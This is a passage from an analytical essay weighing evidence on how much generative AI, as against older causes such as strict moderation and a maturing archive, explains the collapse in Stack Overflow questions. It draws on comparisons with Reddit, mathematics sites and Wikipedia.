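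Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier should remove much of this problem. When Helic and Santos did this, they found that ChatGPT had no consistent effect on scores but a strong negative effect on views. If fewer people read each question and votes held steady, readers voted at a higher rate. That could be because the questions were better or because casual readers who never voted had left. Flat scores are therefore only weak evidence that questions didn't improve, and they are no evidence that questions did.

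Length is just as ambiguous. A longer question may contain the details that Karwin missed, describe a bigger problem, or include padding, such as text written by a chatbot. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT appeared, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement has been imperfect. The change was also small compared with how much questions vary in length. Helic and Santos put it at 6% to 8% of a standard deviation.

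Difficulty ratings seem more directly relevant to the argument, but the two main sets disagree. Helic and Santos trained a classifier on programming exercises from LeetCode, which grades them as easy, medium or hard, and applied it to Stack Overflow. In the first six months after the launch, questions shifted from easy to medium, with no clear change in hard ones. The shift was again small, between 4% and 11% of a standard deviation in the three largest subject groups. Han and colleagues found that advanced questions grew to more than half of the total.

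The longer period explains some of the gap, and the definition of "hard" may explain more. LeetCode's hard exercises are puzzles about algorithms. Somebody whose web service rejects a valid login may need rare expertise even though the problem isn't that kind of puzzle.

Neither rating has passed a demanding test on ordinary questions. The LeetCode classifier did very well on held-out exercises, but its 9,440 examples are 2,360 exercises, each with solutions in four languages. If versions of the same exercise appeared in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than it looks. Han and colleagues checked their AI rater only against the 124 questions on which four people agreed. They left out the 200 on which at least one person disagreed, which are probably the hardest to rate.

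Even if both were measured perfectly, a question's difficulty and its usefulness to others could move in opposite directions. The beginner's question about merging two pandas tables is short and easy, and it might help thousands of people. A question about one company's unusual build system could be long, carefully written and very hard, and help nobody else. A volunteer may enjoy the second more, but the first adds more to the public archive. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School, whose research found a rise in unfamiliar questions, told Knowledge at Wharton that routine questions are what bring in traffic.

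### A rising share of a falling number

The share of advanced questions can rise without people asking more of them. The table applies Han and colleagues' shares to the monthly totals for the whole site, 109,120 questions in November 2022 and 4,166 in December 2025. Their shares come from Python questions alone, so the result is only an illustration.

| Level | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years after | Questions, November 2022 | Questions, December 2025 | Change |
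|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 36,500 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | 16,400 | 2,200 | −86% |

(The shares don't add up to exactly 100%, because the published figures mix averages with readings at particular points.)

On these figures, the number of advanced questions fell far less sharply than the number of basic ones, but still by about six in seven. The total for September 2026 provides a check that doesn't depend on the later shares. Even if all 969 questions that month had been advanced, the number of advanced questions would have fallen by 94% since November 2022.

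The community has lost hard questions as well as easy ones. Some of the people who used to ask hard questions may have left for reasons unrelated to AI. But Helic and Santos also predicted this decline from the first six months. They expected models to improve and users to get better at prompting them, so that people would bring only increasingly hard problems to the site. If they are right, the community can't settle on a fixed set of hard questions, because each better model can answer more of them.

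Sharma's work with Simin Li of Tulane University is the best evidence that one kind of question increased in number. They analyzed about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023 and called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, while questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month. Within seven months, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, their highest share since 2020.

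The site therefore lost about six familiar questions for every novel one it gained. Sharma and Li's definition of novelty is also generous. Their percentages imply a starting point of roughly 43,000 novel questions and 80,000 familiar ones a month, so more than a third of questions were already novel by this standard. An asker can attach up to five tags, and an unusual combination may reflect the choice of labels more than the problem itself. Kim and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting only tags that first appeared after ChatGPT's release. Such tags appeared on 3.34% of questions from people who mainly answer and 1.90% of questions from people who mainly ask. The gap suggests that experts work with new tools more often, but it can't show that their habits changed, because nobody could have used those tags before the release.

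New technology does create questions that an AI model has seen little about. Han and colleagues report, for example, that the tag for OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% of tag use before ChatGPT to 0.150% afterwards. But this growth was far too small to replace what the site lost. In September 2026, Stack Overflow received fewer questions in total than the monthly increase in novel questions that Sharma and Li measured in 2023.

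A smaller site could still serve its remaining askers better if each question got more attention. Early counts in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), the earlier version of Helic and Santos's paper, show no sign that volunteers used the time saved on easy questions to give the others more answers. From the year ending in May 2022 to the year ending in May 2023, questions fell by 16% and answers by 18%, so the number of answers per question fell from 1.28 to 1.25. This small drop may mean nothing, because half of the later year came before ChatGPT and newer questions had less time to collect answers. Volunteers may have put some of the saved time into writing longer answers, since the average answer grew from about 20.5 lines to 22.

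## The view that the decline has older causes

Both views so far take ChatGPT's release as the starting point, but many long-time users of Stack Overflow think the site had been driving people away since about 2014. In their view, AI did so much damage because it finally gave those people somewhere better to go. The question count for September 2026 drew about 700 comments on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. According to Cornelißen, many of them blamed the quick closing of questions, duplicate notices and a rough tone towards beginners, while others replied that the crash came only with AI assistants.

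### The decline before ChatGPT

The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, ties the start of the decline to 2014, when Stack Overflow made its moderation more efficient. Moderators began to close more questions, close them faster and remove weak ones more thoroughly. The newsletter's writer, Gergely Orosz, stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. The timing and his experience don't establish that stricter moderation caused the decline, but many other users describe the same experience.

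In March 2020, lockdowns cut developers off from the colleagues they normally asked, and the number of questions on Stack Overflow jumped. It began to fall again in June, faster than before. Some of that fall was presumably the surge wearing off, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* says developers were also turning to videos and, from around 2020, to programming groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed. Stack Overflow had no response to the videos or the groups.

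Other communities were shrinking too. *Software Engineers' Questions and Answers on Stack Exchange* (2023) followed a smaller site in the same network, about software design and practice, from 2010 to 2020. The number of questions fell steadily after 2011, but the number without an accepted answer hardly changed, so the share without one rose from 32% to 56%. Those percentages imply that total questions fell by about 43%, and questions with an accepted answer by about 63%. On Reddit, forums for idle curiosity such as r/explainlikeimfive were losing about 18% of their posts a year, relative to forums of similar size, for at least five years before ChatGPT. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no change in that rate afterwards.

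Some of the evidence for older causes is weaker. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call AI an accelerant and not the sole cause. They say that Stack Overflow's owner laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023, before the AI trend, but that was almost a year after ChatGPT's release and a few months after the moderators' strike. Their other example, the closure of Yahoo Answers in 2021, did come before ChatGPT.

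### Duplicates, downvotes and beginners

Suppose the beginner with the two pandas tables had missed an existing page about her error and posted her question. A volunteer recognises it, closes it as a duplicate and links to the old page. She has a correct answer within minutes, but she sees a refusal, may not understand how the old answer applies to her tables, and can't reopen the question on her own. If enough of her questions are badly received, an algorithm bars her from asking more.

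Volunteers know about this problem. When Stack Overflow staff asked for ideas on the site's discussion forum in February 2025, one popular proposal was to present duplicates as good news, in green, because they usually give the asker a perfect answer immediately. Another was to stop holding bad questions from years ago against people who had since improved. The staff also reported that 20% of new questions were deleted, 22% were closed, and another 36% stayed open but got no answer. These figures are from two years after ChatGPT's release, so they can't explain a decline that began in 2014.

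In *An Empirical Study on Neophytes of Stack Overflow*, Al Jobair, Mohammad and colleagues studied beginners on the site in 2020. They defined beginners as users who had registered in the last 45 days or had no more than 50 reputation points, about 90% of all accounts. Beginners averaged 1.9 posts that year, against 7.2 for everyone else. The researchers read 968 posts by 300 beginners, queried the full database, and concluded that beginners faced harsh moderation, neglect, closed and deleted posts, and unexplained downvotes.

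Some of that result comes from how the group is defined. Five upvotes on one question would lift a user above 50 points, so the group leaves out anyone whose first posts were well received, except recent arrivals.

The company's own statements are harder to dismiss. Jay Hanlon, a company executive, wrote in 2018 that "Stack Overflow isn't very welcoming," and users in a later satisfaction survey named the unwelcoming atmosphere as their main frustration. Al Jobair and colleagues report that 73% of developers surveyed in 2019, and 70.6% in 2020, found the site as welcoming as the year before. They conclude that nothing had improved, but some of those developers may have found the site welcoming all along.

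Tickoo, Chauhan and Gupta (2022), in *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies*, reached a milder conclusion. They counted users as newcomers for their first 12 months and found that newcomers wrote about 47% of all accepted answers, which suggested little bias against them. But everyone who joined in 2008 counted as a newcomer during their first year, including the experts who built the archive. The result also concerns people who answer, while most complaints come from people who ask. Some of the paper's counts look wrong. It gives 30,000 questions for the busiest month, but the Data Explorer shows more than 200,000.

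Many newcomers don't return. Alam and Vassileva (2021) report that more than half of users contribute only once. Slag and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Al Jobair and colleagues, put the share at 47% and found that new users' posts were more likely to disappear or get no response. They did not find that new users posted more duplicates. Leaving after one post isn't always a bad sign, since somebody who gets a good answer may have no reason to come back.

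Defenders of strict standards think the complaints ignore what volunteers have to read. In *Stack Overflow Culture* (2018), Skeet, one of the site's best-known answerers, describes questions that consisted only of a link to a photo of a homework assignment. He thinks experience helps people write good questions but isn't necessary. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) records complaints from both groups. Established users resented "help vampires," who ask things they could have solved with a little effort, and newcomers said that fast answerers had already answered all the easy questions. The paper treats the rising share of unanswered, deleted and moderated questions as a sign that posts were getting worse, but stricter moderators or fewer answerers could also explain the trend.

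### Explaining a rejection

It's hard to tell whether harsh treatment drives people away, because people whose questions get a bad reception probably differ from those whose questions don't. *Not Good Enough, but Try Again!* (Aaltonen and Wattal, 2025) addresses this problem by studying a change Stack Overflow made in 2013, when it rewrote the notice on rejected questions to explain more clearly what was wrong. Newcomers had no control over whether their first question was rejected shortly before or after the change, so the two groups should have been much alike. Any sudden jump in the share who posted again was probably due to the new notice. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity in time.

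The clearer notice raised the share of rejected users who came back by about 21.7 percentage points. These extra people went on to ask more questions, on average. The researchers found no evidence that individual users wrote better posts or more of them. The notice worked by keeping people who would otherwise have left. Wattal told The Inquirer, in *Nobody likes rejection. Here's how to soften the blow* (2025), that the site gained posts without a significant loss of quality.

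Temple University's *If at first you don't succeed, try, try again?* (2025) describes the study as a survey in which people looked at sample rejections. The published abstract instead describes a natural experiment on what real contributors did, which is much stronger evidence. Aaltonen and Wattal tried many variants of the calculation in an earlier version, *Rejecting and Retaining New Contributors in Open Knowledge Collaboration* (2020), and small changes in method didn't affect the finding. But the design assumes that nothing else changed at the same moment, such as which questions volunteers chose to reject.

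This is the best evidence that Stack Overflow lost contributors because of how it treated beginners. It also shows that a site can keep its standards and lose fewer people. But the site introduced the clearer notice in 2013, a year before its busiest month, so the notice was already in place during the long decline. Either the remaining harshness mattered more than the notice, or most of the decline had another cause.

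### A mature archive needs fewer questions

Tickoo and colleagues suggest a harmless cause for the decline. Once the site has a good page on a common error, people who hit that error can read the page without posting. Two-thirds of the 16 million accounts in their data had never posted a question or an answer. As the archive grows, fewer problems are new, so a falling number of questions can mean that people are finding the answers they need on existing pages.

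The idea that the archive filled up with answers fits a slow decline well. It also fits the software engineering site, where the questions that disappeared were mostly of the kind that used to get an accepted answer. It doesn't fit a sudden change, because the archive was hardly any fuller in January 2023 than in November 2022. Software also keeps changing, so the archive is never complete.

### The company's reply of October 2026

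On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community responded to the latest reports of the site's death with a blog post whose title calls them "greatly exaggerated." In the passage that Slashdot reprinted, the executive argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the disappearance of the knowledge and the company.

The only figure in that passage is the 64% of survey respondents who visit less often for simple questions. On its own, this is evidence of lost use, but it doesn't measure how much less these people visit, or whether the harder questions that some developers report asking make up for it. The survey also doesn't represent developers who have stopped paying attention to Stack Overflow, since they are the least likely to fill it in. The rest of the case cites AI models that train on the archive, and products including an exchange where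 AI agents share solutions, a revived profile page called Developer Story, and a new version of the company's private knowledge tool. These suggest that the company may survive and that people still use old answers, but not that they still write new ones.

In August 2023, Stack Overflow called widely shared graphs of its traffic inaccurate, partly because it had, for privacy reasons, changed how it measured visits. That objection doesn't apply to the monthly question counts.

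The company's reply also gives little support to the idea that the decline has older causes. The passage attributes changes in what developers do to AI, and doesn't mention closed questions or how beginners are treated.

### From 7% a year to 71% a year

The monthly counts allow a rough test. The average yearly rate of decline between two months is

$$r = 1-\left(\frac{Q_{\text{end}}}{Q_{\text{start}}}\right)^{1/n}$$

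where $Q$ is the number of questions in each month and $n$ the number of years between them. From March 2014 to November 2022, questions fell from 207,169 to 109,120 in 8.67 years, or about 7% a year. From then to September 2026 they fell to 969 in 3.83 years, or about 71% a year.

If questions had kept falling at 7% a year, Stack Overflow would have received about 82,000 in September 2026 and wouldn't have dropped to 969 a month until the 2080s. Strict closing, downvotes and a full archive had all existed for years, and none of them became ten times worse at the end of 2022. So the older causes can't explain the collapse if they continued to have the same effect as before. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the site might eventually have faded without AI. That is possible, but it would have had decades to change course.

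The break doesn't prove that all the missing questions went to AI, because a community can also collapse when the loss of some members drives others away. Suppose a site gets 100 questions a day and its volunteers have time to answer 150. If 7% of the volunteers leave every year, the rest can still answer everything for five years. In the sixth year they have time for only 97. Some askers get no reply and don't come back, the volunteers find less worth answering, and both groups leave faster. The number of questions then drops sharply even though nothing outside the site has changed.

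Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for people who write software for the Ethereum blockchain, lost most of its experts' work before the number of questions fell. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that users with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022, and nearly all of 2022 came before ChatGPT's release. The number of questions held up until 2022, then fell from 8,316 that year to 873 in 2025, while the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. Cryptocurrency prices also crashed in 2022, which may have reduced the number of developers with questions.

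It is much more likely that ChatGPT set off a spiral on Stack Overflow, or sped up one that had barely begun, than that one started by itself just as ChatGPT came out. The 71% would then include both questions that people took to a chatbot and questions they stopped posting because too few people were left to answer them. If chatbots vanished, people would have a reason to post the first kind again, but few volunteers would be there to answer.

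Yearly totals fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, a pattern that either better AI or a worsening spiral would produce. In *The Decline of Stack Overflow*, Weiss compared topics between November 2022 and November 2024 and found the largest drops in basics such as lists, loops and strings, and in data tools such as pandas. AI handles these subjects well, but they are also the ones beginners ask about, and beginners post most of the duplicates that volunteers close.

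## How much of the fall generative AI caused

Stack Overflow's decline became about ten times steeper at the end of 2022, so something new must have happened around then. To measure how much of the loss ChatGPT caused, researchers need a comparison, ideally a similar community that AI didn't affect. No perfect comparison exists, so they have tried foreign programming sites, mathematics sites, Stack Overflow's own past, other popular websites and Reddit, each of which can give misleading results in a different way.

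### Sites that ChatGPT couldn't easily replace

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) made one of the first estimates in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow with those on four other sites from January 2022 to the end of May 2023. Two of these, the Russian-language edition of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, serve programmers in countries where OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics. The free ChatGPT of early 2023 was bad at mathematics and scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.

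Their difference-in-differences model is

$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta\,\text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

where $p$ is the site and $t$ the week. The term $\alpha_p$ allows for some sites being bigger than others, and $\lambda_t$ for anything that affects all of them in the same week, such as a shared holiday. $\text{Treated}$ equals 1 only for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, so $\beta$ measures how far Stack Overflow then moved away from the other four. It came out at −0.163. Because the model uses logarithms, that is a fall of $1 - e^{-0.163}$, or 15%.

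The 15% is an average over 25 weeks in which many people were still discovering ChatGPT. The weekly gap began to widen steadily about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 over those six months. If 40,000 was 25% below what the site would have had without ChatGPT, the site would have had about 53,000, and ChatGPT would account for about 13,000 of the 20,000 lost weekly posts, or roughly two-thirds.

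Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound because Russian and Chinese programmers could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN (software that hides a user's location), which would make the gap look smaller. They are right about that bias, but other errors make the gap look larger. Anything that hurt only Stack Overflow would count as an effect of ChatGPT, because the model cannot separate the two.

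Seasonal differences are another problem. The period before the release runs from January to November, which includes a summer, while the period after it covers only winter and spring. If students ask fewer mathematics questions in summer, the mathematics sites will look busier after the release for reasons unrelated to AI, and Stack Overflow's relative fall will look too large. The researchers got similar results when they started the data in 2019 and when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites, but neither check removes this problem. The later period still covers only winter and spring, and the second check leaves the mathematics sites as the only comparison.

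The margin of error is also wide, running from a fall of about 5% to one of about 24% for posts. For questions alone, the estimate is a 10% fall, and the range just includes zero.

The researchers also looked at whether ChatGPT had reduced only the number of bad posts. They recorded each post's score five weeks after it was posted, so older posts didn't have more time to collect votes. The share of posts with negative scores stayed flat. The share of questions with positive scores rose slightly for a while, mostly because the share that scored zero fell.

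Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of 89,184 developers is weaker evidence. Among developers of similar age, experience and occupation, those who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points, or 2.7%, less likely to contribute at least once a week. That is much smaller than a 15% fall in posts. But Stack Overflow recruited respondents largely through its own site, so people who had switched to ChatGPT and stopped visiting were the least likely to answer. The survey also can't show whether ChatGPT use or less frequent contribution came first.

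By 2024, programmers in Russia and China had models as good as the original ChatGPT, and newer models had become much better at mathematics. The four comparison sites therefore no longer showed what happens without AI, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided not to extend the comparison. Their estimate covers the first six months, and most of Stack Overflow's decline came later.

### The same weeks a year earlier

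In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated that Stack Overflow had lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%, by March 2023. They used daily traffic to the 1,000 most popular websites to build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other sites whose combined traffic closely matched Stack Overflow's until ChatGPT came out. For example, the mix might be half of one site's traffic plus a third of another's. The mix's traffic after ChatGPT's release serves as a forecast of Stack Overflow's, and the shortfall from that forecast is the estimated effect.

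The researchers' traffic data began in September 2022, so they had only about 90 days before ChatGPT's release to match Stack Overflow against hundreds of candidate websites. With that many candidates, some mixture will fit well by luck. Their method discards most of the candidates, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Some of the websites in the mixture may also have lost visitors to ChatGPT, which would make the estimate of its effect on Stack Overflow too low.

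The researchers compared the number of questions under the 50 most popular topic tags from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the number in the same weeks a year earlier. If Python questions dip every Christmas, the dip occurs in both years and cancels out. A steady decline mostly cancels too, because it would lower the count by the same proportion between autumn and spring in each year, but a decline that was already speeding up wouldn't. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the researchers put the fall at more than 10% per topic.

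Estimates of the average loss of questions in the first few months are close, at about 10% from the comparison with foreign and mathematics sites, over 10% from the year-earlier comparison, and 14% from Xue's team. The three comparisons have different weaknesses, so one flaw is unlikely to have produced all three estimates. However, each estimate would include the effect of any shock that hit only Stack Overflow in the winter of 2022–23. The site's ban on AI-written posts, which began within a week of ChatGPT's release, is one such shock, though ChatGPT caused the ban too.

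Burtch and colleagues repeated the year-earlier comparison on Reddit communities that discuss the same programming topics and found no fall. They attribute the difference to "social fabric," the bonds between members, which they think a chatbot replaces less well than information. But they found no matching community for several topics, and Reddit differs from Stack Overflow in many ways besides friendliness.

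### Reddit and the 66 placebo dates

The most careful test on Reddit is *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, by Hazem Ibrahim and Yasir Zaki of New York University Abu Dhabi. They suspected that earlier studies disagreed because communities always grow and shrink at different rates, so an ordinary difference in growth can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Ibrahim and Zaki sorted communities by the kind of reply that would satisfy the asker. In 26 informational communities, such as r/legaladvice, r/techsupport and r/learnpython, the asker wants a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis, which a chatbot could supply. In 29 support communities, such as r/GriefSupport, the asker wants a response from a person. In six curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, people ask questions mainly for fun. The comparison group was 90 hobby communities of similar sizes,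 such as r/knitting and r/houseplants, where members mostly post photos and projects. They fixed these groups before looking at any results.

The study compared posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with posts from December 2022 to May 2023, so that both periods covered the same months of the year. It then repeated the calculation at 66 placebo dates, which were pretend release dates from before ChatGPT existed. The further the estimates at these dates are from zero, the faster the two groups were drifting apart without ChatGPT.

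| Communities, relative to hobby communities | Change after ChatGPT's release | Average over 66 placebo dates | Range over placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (26) | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12% to +10% |
| Support (29) | −1.8% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity (6) | −18.3% | −17.9% | −25% to −10% |

The 18% fall in the curiosity communities only continues their earlier decline, and all 66 placebo dates also gave a fall. It is therefore not strong evidence that people took their idle questions to ChatGPT, despite its p-value of 0.002.

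For informational communities, the average over the placebo dates is almost zero, so the method seems sound there. The estimated 5.1% rise could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval excludes any fall larger than 3.4%, including the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn reported for 17 Reddit advice communities in 2025.

The correction is less reassuring for support communities, which had been gaining about 11% a year on the hobby communities and then stopped gaining. They ended up more than 11% below that trend. Ibrahim and Zaki rightly don't claim an effect here, since the placebo results for this group range from a 17% fall to a 27% rise. The data are too noisy to show whether support communities were affected.

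### How far to trust the Reddit result

Before they ran the comparison, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that a real fall in informational communities would have to be about 14% for their design to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is compatible with the claim to rule out a fall of more than 3.4%, because that limit depends on the estimate they obtained, which was above zero. If luck pushed the estimate up, the 3.4% limit is too strict.

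The largest upward error among the 66 placebo dates was about 10%, which gives a rough idea of how much error chance could produce. A real fall of 4% combined with an error of that size would give roughly the observed result. A real fall of 8.3% would need an upward error of about 15% to give the same result, which is more than any placebo date produced. A small decline therefore remains possible, but a decline as large as Stack Overflow's early one is very unlikely across these communities as a group.

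Only four of the 26 communities (r/AskProgramming, r/learnprogramming, r/learnpython and r/excel) are mainly about code or formulas, and each community counts equally in the average. If those four had lost 25% of their posts and the other 22 had lost none, the group's average would have fallen by only about 4%. The study is therefore weak evidence about programmers on Reddit, and the year-earlier comparison by Burtch and colleagues is still better evidence about them.

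ChatGPT may also have drawn questions away from the hobby communities. These include r/suggestmeabook and r/Cooking, where a chatbot can answer many of the questions. If hobbyists did turn to ChatGPT, the comparison would understate the loss in informational communities. The error is probably small, because there are 90 hobby communities and many of them are devoted to pictures.

The most serious limit is that the main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots and the models were much weaker. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore also compared January 2021 to November 2022 with January 2024 to November 2025. Informational communities rose by 24% relative to hobby communities. The researchers don't attribute this rise to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began to put AI-written summaries above its American search results that May.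 Both changes may have affected how many people reached Reddit and what they did there. Only one placebo comparison of this length was possible, and it also showed a rise of about 10% before ChatGPT existed.

The 24% could still conceal a real fall, but only if other influences were large. To conceal a loss of 8.3%, AI-written posts and visitors sent by search engines would together have had to add about a third to the number of posts in informational communities, relative to hobby ones.

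The researchers tested the first of these possibilities with software that scores how much a text looks like a language model's work. They compared the change in average scores across 274,411 posts and didn't label individual posts, because that would have meant wrongly accusing some people. The share of AI-written posts seemed to have risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities. The difference would have had to be 5.1 points for a fall of 8.3% to become possible again in the main comparison. The upper end of the margin of error exceeds 5.1 points under three of the four models used to calibrate the software, so the result is reassuring but not conclusive. The check on comments is weaker, because the software could hardly detect replies written by two of the four models.

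### Fewer readers on Wikipedia, but hardly fewer editors

On Wikipedia, reading and contributing are separate activities, which makes it possible to see whether AI affects them differently.

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of 2023, write encyclopedia articles for thousands of popular Wikipedia titles, then measured how similar each was to the real article. Where the two were similar, a reader could get much the same information from ChatGPT. The main analysis covers 2,206 articles that editors created since January 2020, and compares the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after.

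In their first six months, articles that ChatGPT could imitate well lost about 29,000 views a month relative to other articles. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but this result is only borderline significant, and the effect on edits was close to zero for articles older than ten months.

These are relative losses. Views and edits of the easily imitated articles hardly changed after the release, while the other articles gained. The gap reflects substitution only if both kinds would otherwise have gained equally, and there is reason to doubt that. GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so the articles it imitated badly probably include many about later events, and news can increase an article's readership for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The analysis also covers articles only while they are new, so it mostly observes different articles before and after the release.

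Studies of Wikipedia editing as a whole have found little sign that AI changed it. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared language editions whose readers had access to ChatGPT with editions whose readers didn't. The number of edits changed significantly in Italian and Urdu, which had access, but also in Farsi, Russian, Uzbek and Vietnamese, which didn't, so the pattern doesn't suggest that ChatGPT was the cause. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia, up to July 2025. It found some short-term changes after ChatGPT's release but little evidence that AI had altered the long-run trends, which already included a shrinking group of editors doing more of the work of running the site.

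The clearest evidence of lost readers concerns Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to compare visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same with French.

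English articles received an average of 4,222 search visits a month before the change and 3,559 after it, a fall of 15.7%. Their German counterparts went from 624 to 557, a fall of 10.8%. English articles therefore kept 84.3% of their visits, about 5.5% less than the 89.2% that German articles kept. The gap with French articles was 4.8%. Most of the fall in English visits also occurred in German and French, so that part can't be due to AI Overviews, though it could be due to chatbots, which all three groups of readers could use.

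About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole effect had fallen on American readers, their search visits would have dropped by around 12% to 14%. That is probably too high, because Google extended AI Overviews to other countries during 2024. The estimate also uses only five months of data from before the change. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the researchers' measure of search visits.

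The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. The Foundation's Marshall Miller attributed the fall to "generative AI and social media," in a statement that FlowingData (2025) reprinted. The Pew Research Center later cited the figure with AI as the only cause. The figure is a before-and-after comparison with no comparison group, and the Foundation had just changed how it counts views. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that staff noticed a burst of apparently human visits around May 2025, found that they came from bots built to avoid detection, and reclassified the traffic from March to August. If similar bots were counted as people in 2024, part of the 8% fall comes from the change in counting.

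Wikipedia has probably lost some readers to AI, perhaps 5% to 10%, and few if any edits. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) similarly describes the research as finding mixed effects on reading and muted effects on editing.

### Why some communities held up

The social-ties explanation has some support outside these studies. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an experiment in which people rated a supportive message as less helpful once they knew that an AI had written it. But the opposite result is equally plausible. Because a chatbot doesn't judge, people might take their most personal problems to it first, and the communities with the closest ties would then lose the most. The Reddit data can't settle this, because support communities and informational communities were already diverging.

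Other evidence suggests that social ties weren't the main thing protecting communities in early 2023. Reddit's informational communities, where people come mostly for facts, didn't shrink. The mathematics sites are an even better test because they run on the same software as Stack Overflow, with the same votes, reputation points and closed questions, so there is little reason to think they are much more sociable. Yet they held up much better, at a time when ChatGPT was good at code and bad at mathematics. The Russian edition of Stack Overflow also held up better, and the obvious difference there was access to ChatGPT.

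The losses within Stack Overflow fit the explanation that activity fell most for the kinds of question AI could answer. Burtch and colleagues found large falls for Python, CSS and pandas, where a question usually concerns a self-contained piece of code, and small ones for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, where the answer may depend on how one company has set up its systems. Across 69 programming languages and tools, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell more where programmers had published more code for a model to learn from, with a correlation of −0.45. Posts about CUDA, which programmers use to run AI software on graphics cards, rose slightly. Han and colleagues found that popular topics had not been losing ground to rare ones between 2019 and 2022, so this pattern doesn't look like an older trend continuing.

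The kind of question can't be the whole explanation, though, because Python questions fell sharply on Stack Overflow while Reddit's programming communities didn't shrink. Part of the reason may be that many Reddit posts aren't questions, and a chatbot is less likely to replace those. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's strict rules also make people with a borderline question more likely to try a chatbot instead. If so, problems the site had before generative AI made AI's effect larger.

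Search engines had been answering idle questions for years before ChatGPT, so the people most willing to ask a machine may have already left curiosity communities.

Drift that was already under way explains much of the disagreement between studies of Reddit. Different types of communities there can move apart by about 30% in a single year with no outside event, which is more than most of the effects researchers have attributed to AI. An estimate of a few percent in either direction is therefore hard to interpret unless the study repeats its analysis on placebo dates, when no relevant event happened.

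### What the placebo dates mean for Stack Overflow

Ibrahim and Zaki limit their claims to Reddit, so they don't dispute the estimates for Stack Overflow. They think the two sites may have responded differently. Their placebo dates show that a method that ignores drift can produce a false effect of almost any size on Reddit. Whether such a method also produced a false effect on Stack Overflow depends on how Stack Overflow was drifting.

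The yearly totals allow a crude check on whether the 2023 fall continued an older decline. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by an average of about 8% a year from 2017 to 2022, then by 41% in 2023. The earlier rate varied somewhat around the pandemic, but the decline clearly sped up in 2023, while the curiosity communities on Reddit kept to their old rate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also checked that Stack Overflow and the four other sites had moved in a similar way during 2022, which is a partial placebo test.

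The placebo result weakens confidence in the exact size of the early estimates. Drift between a programming site and a mathematics site could easily produce the difference between 10% and 15%, and nobody has published a full set of placebo dates for that comparison. Drift of 8% a year would also matter if it applied to Stack Overflow and not to the others, but it would account for only a few percentage points of the estimated effect, which reached 25% over six months.

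Since 2023 there has been no comparable group of programmers without good AI, so the only way to estimate AI's share of the later fall is to extend the old trend, which is risky. At the old rate of 7% a year, Stack Overflow would have lost about 27,000 of its 109,000 monthly questions by September 2026. It lost 108,000, so the old trend accounts for about a quarter of the loss. Doubling the old rate, to allow for a decline that was already speeding up, raises that to about 44%. The rest is a rough upper limit on AI's share, including any spiral of departures it set off.

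## Which new and casual users stop asking or do not return

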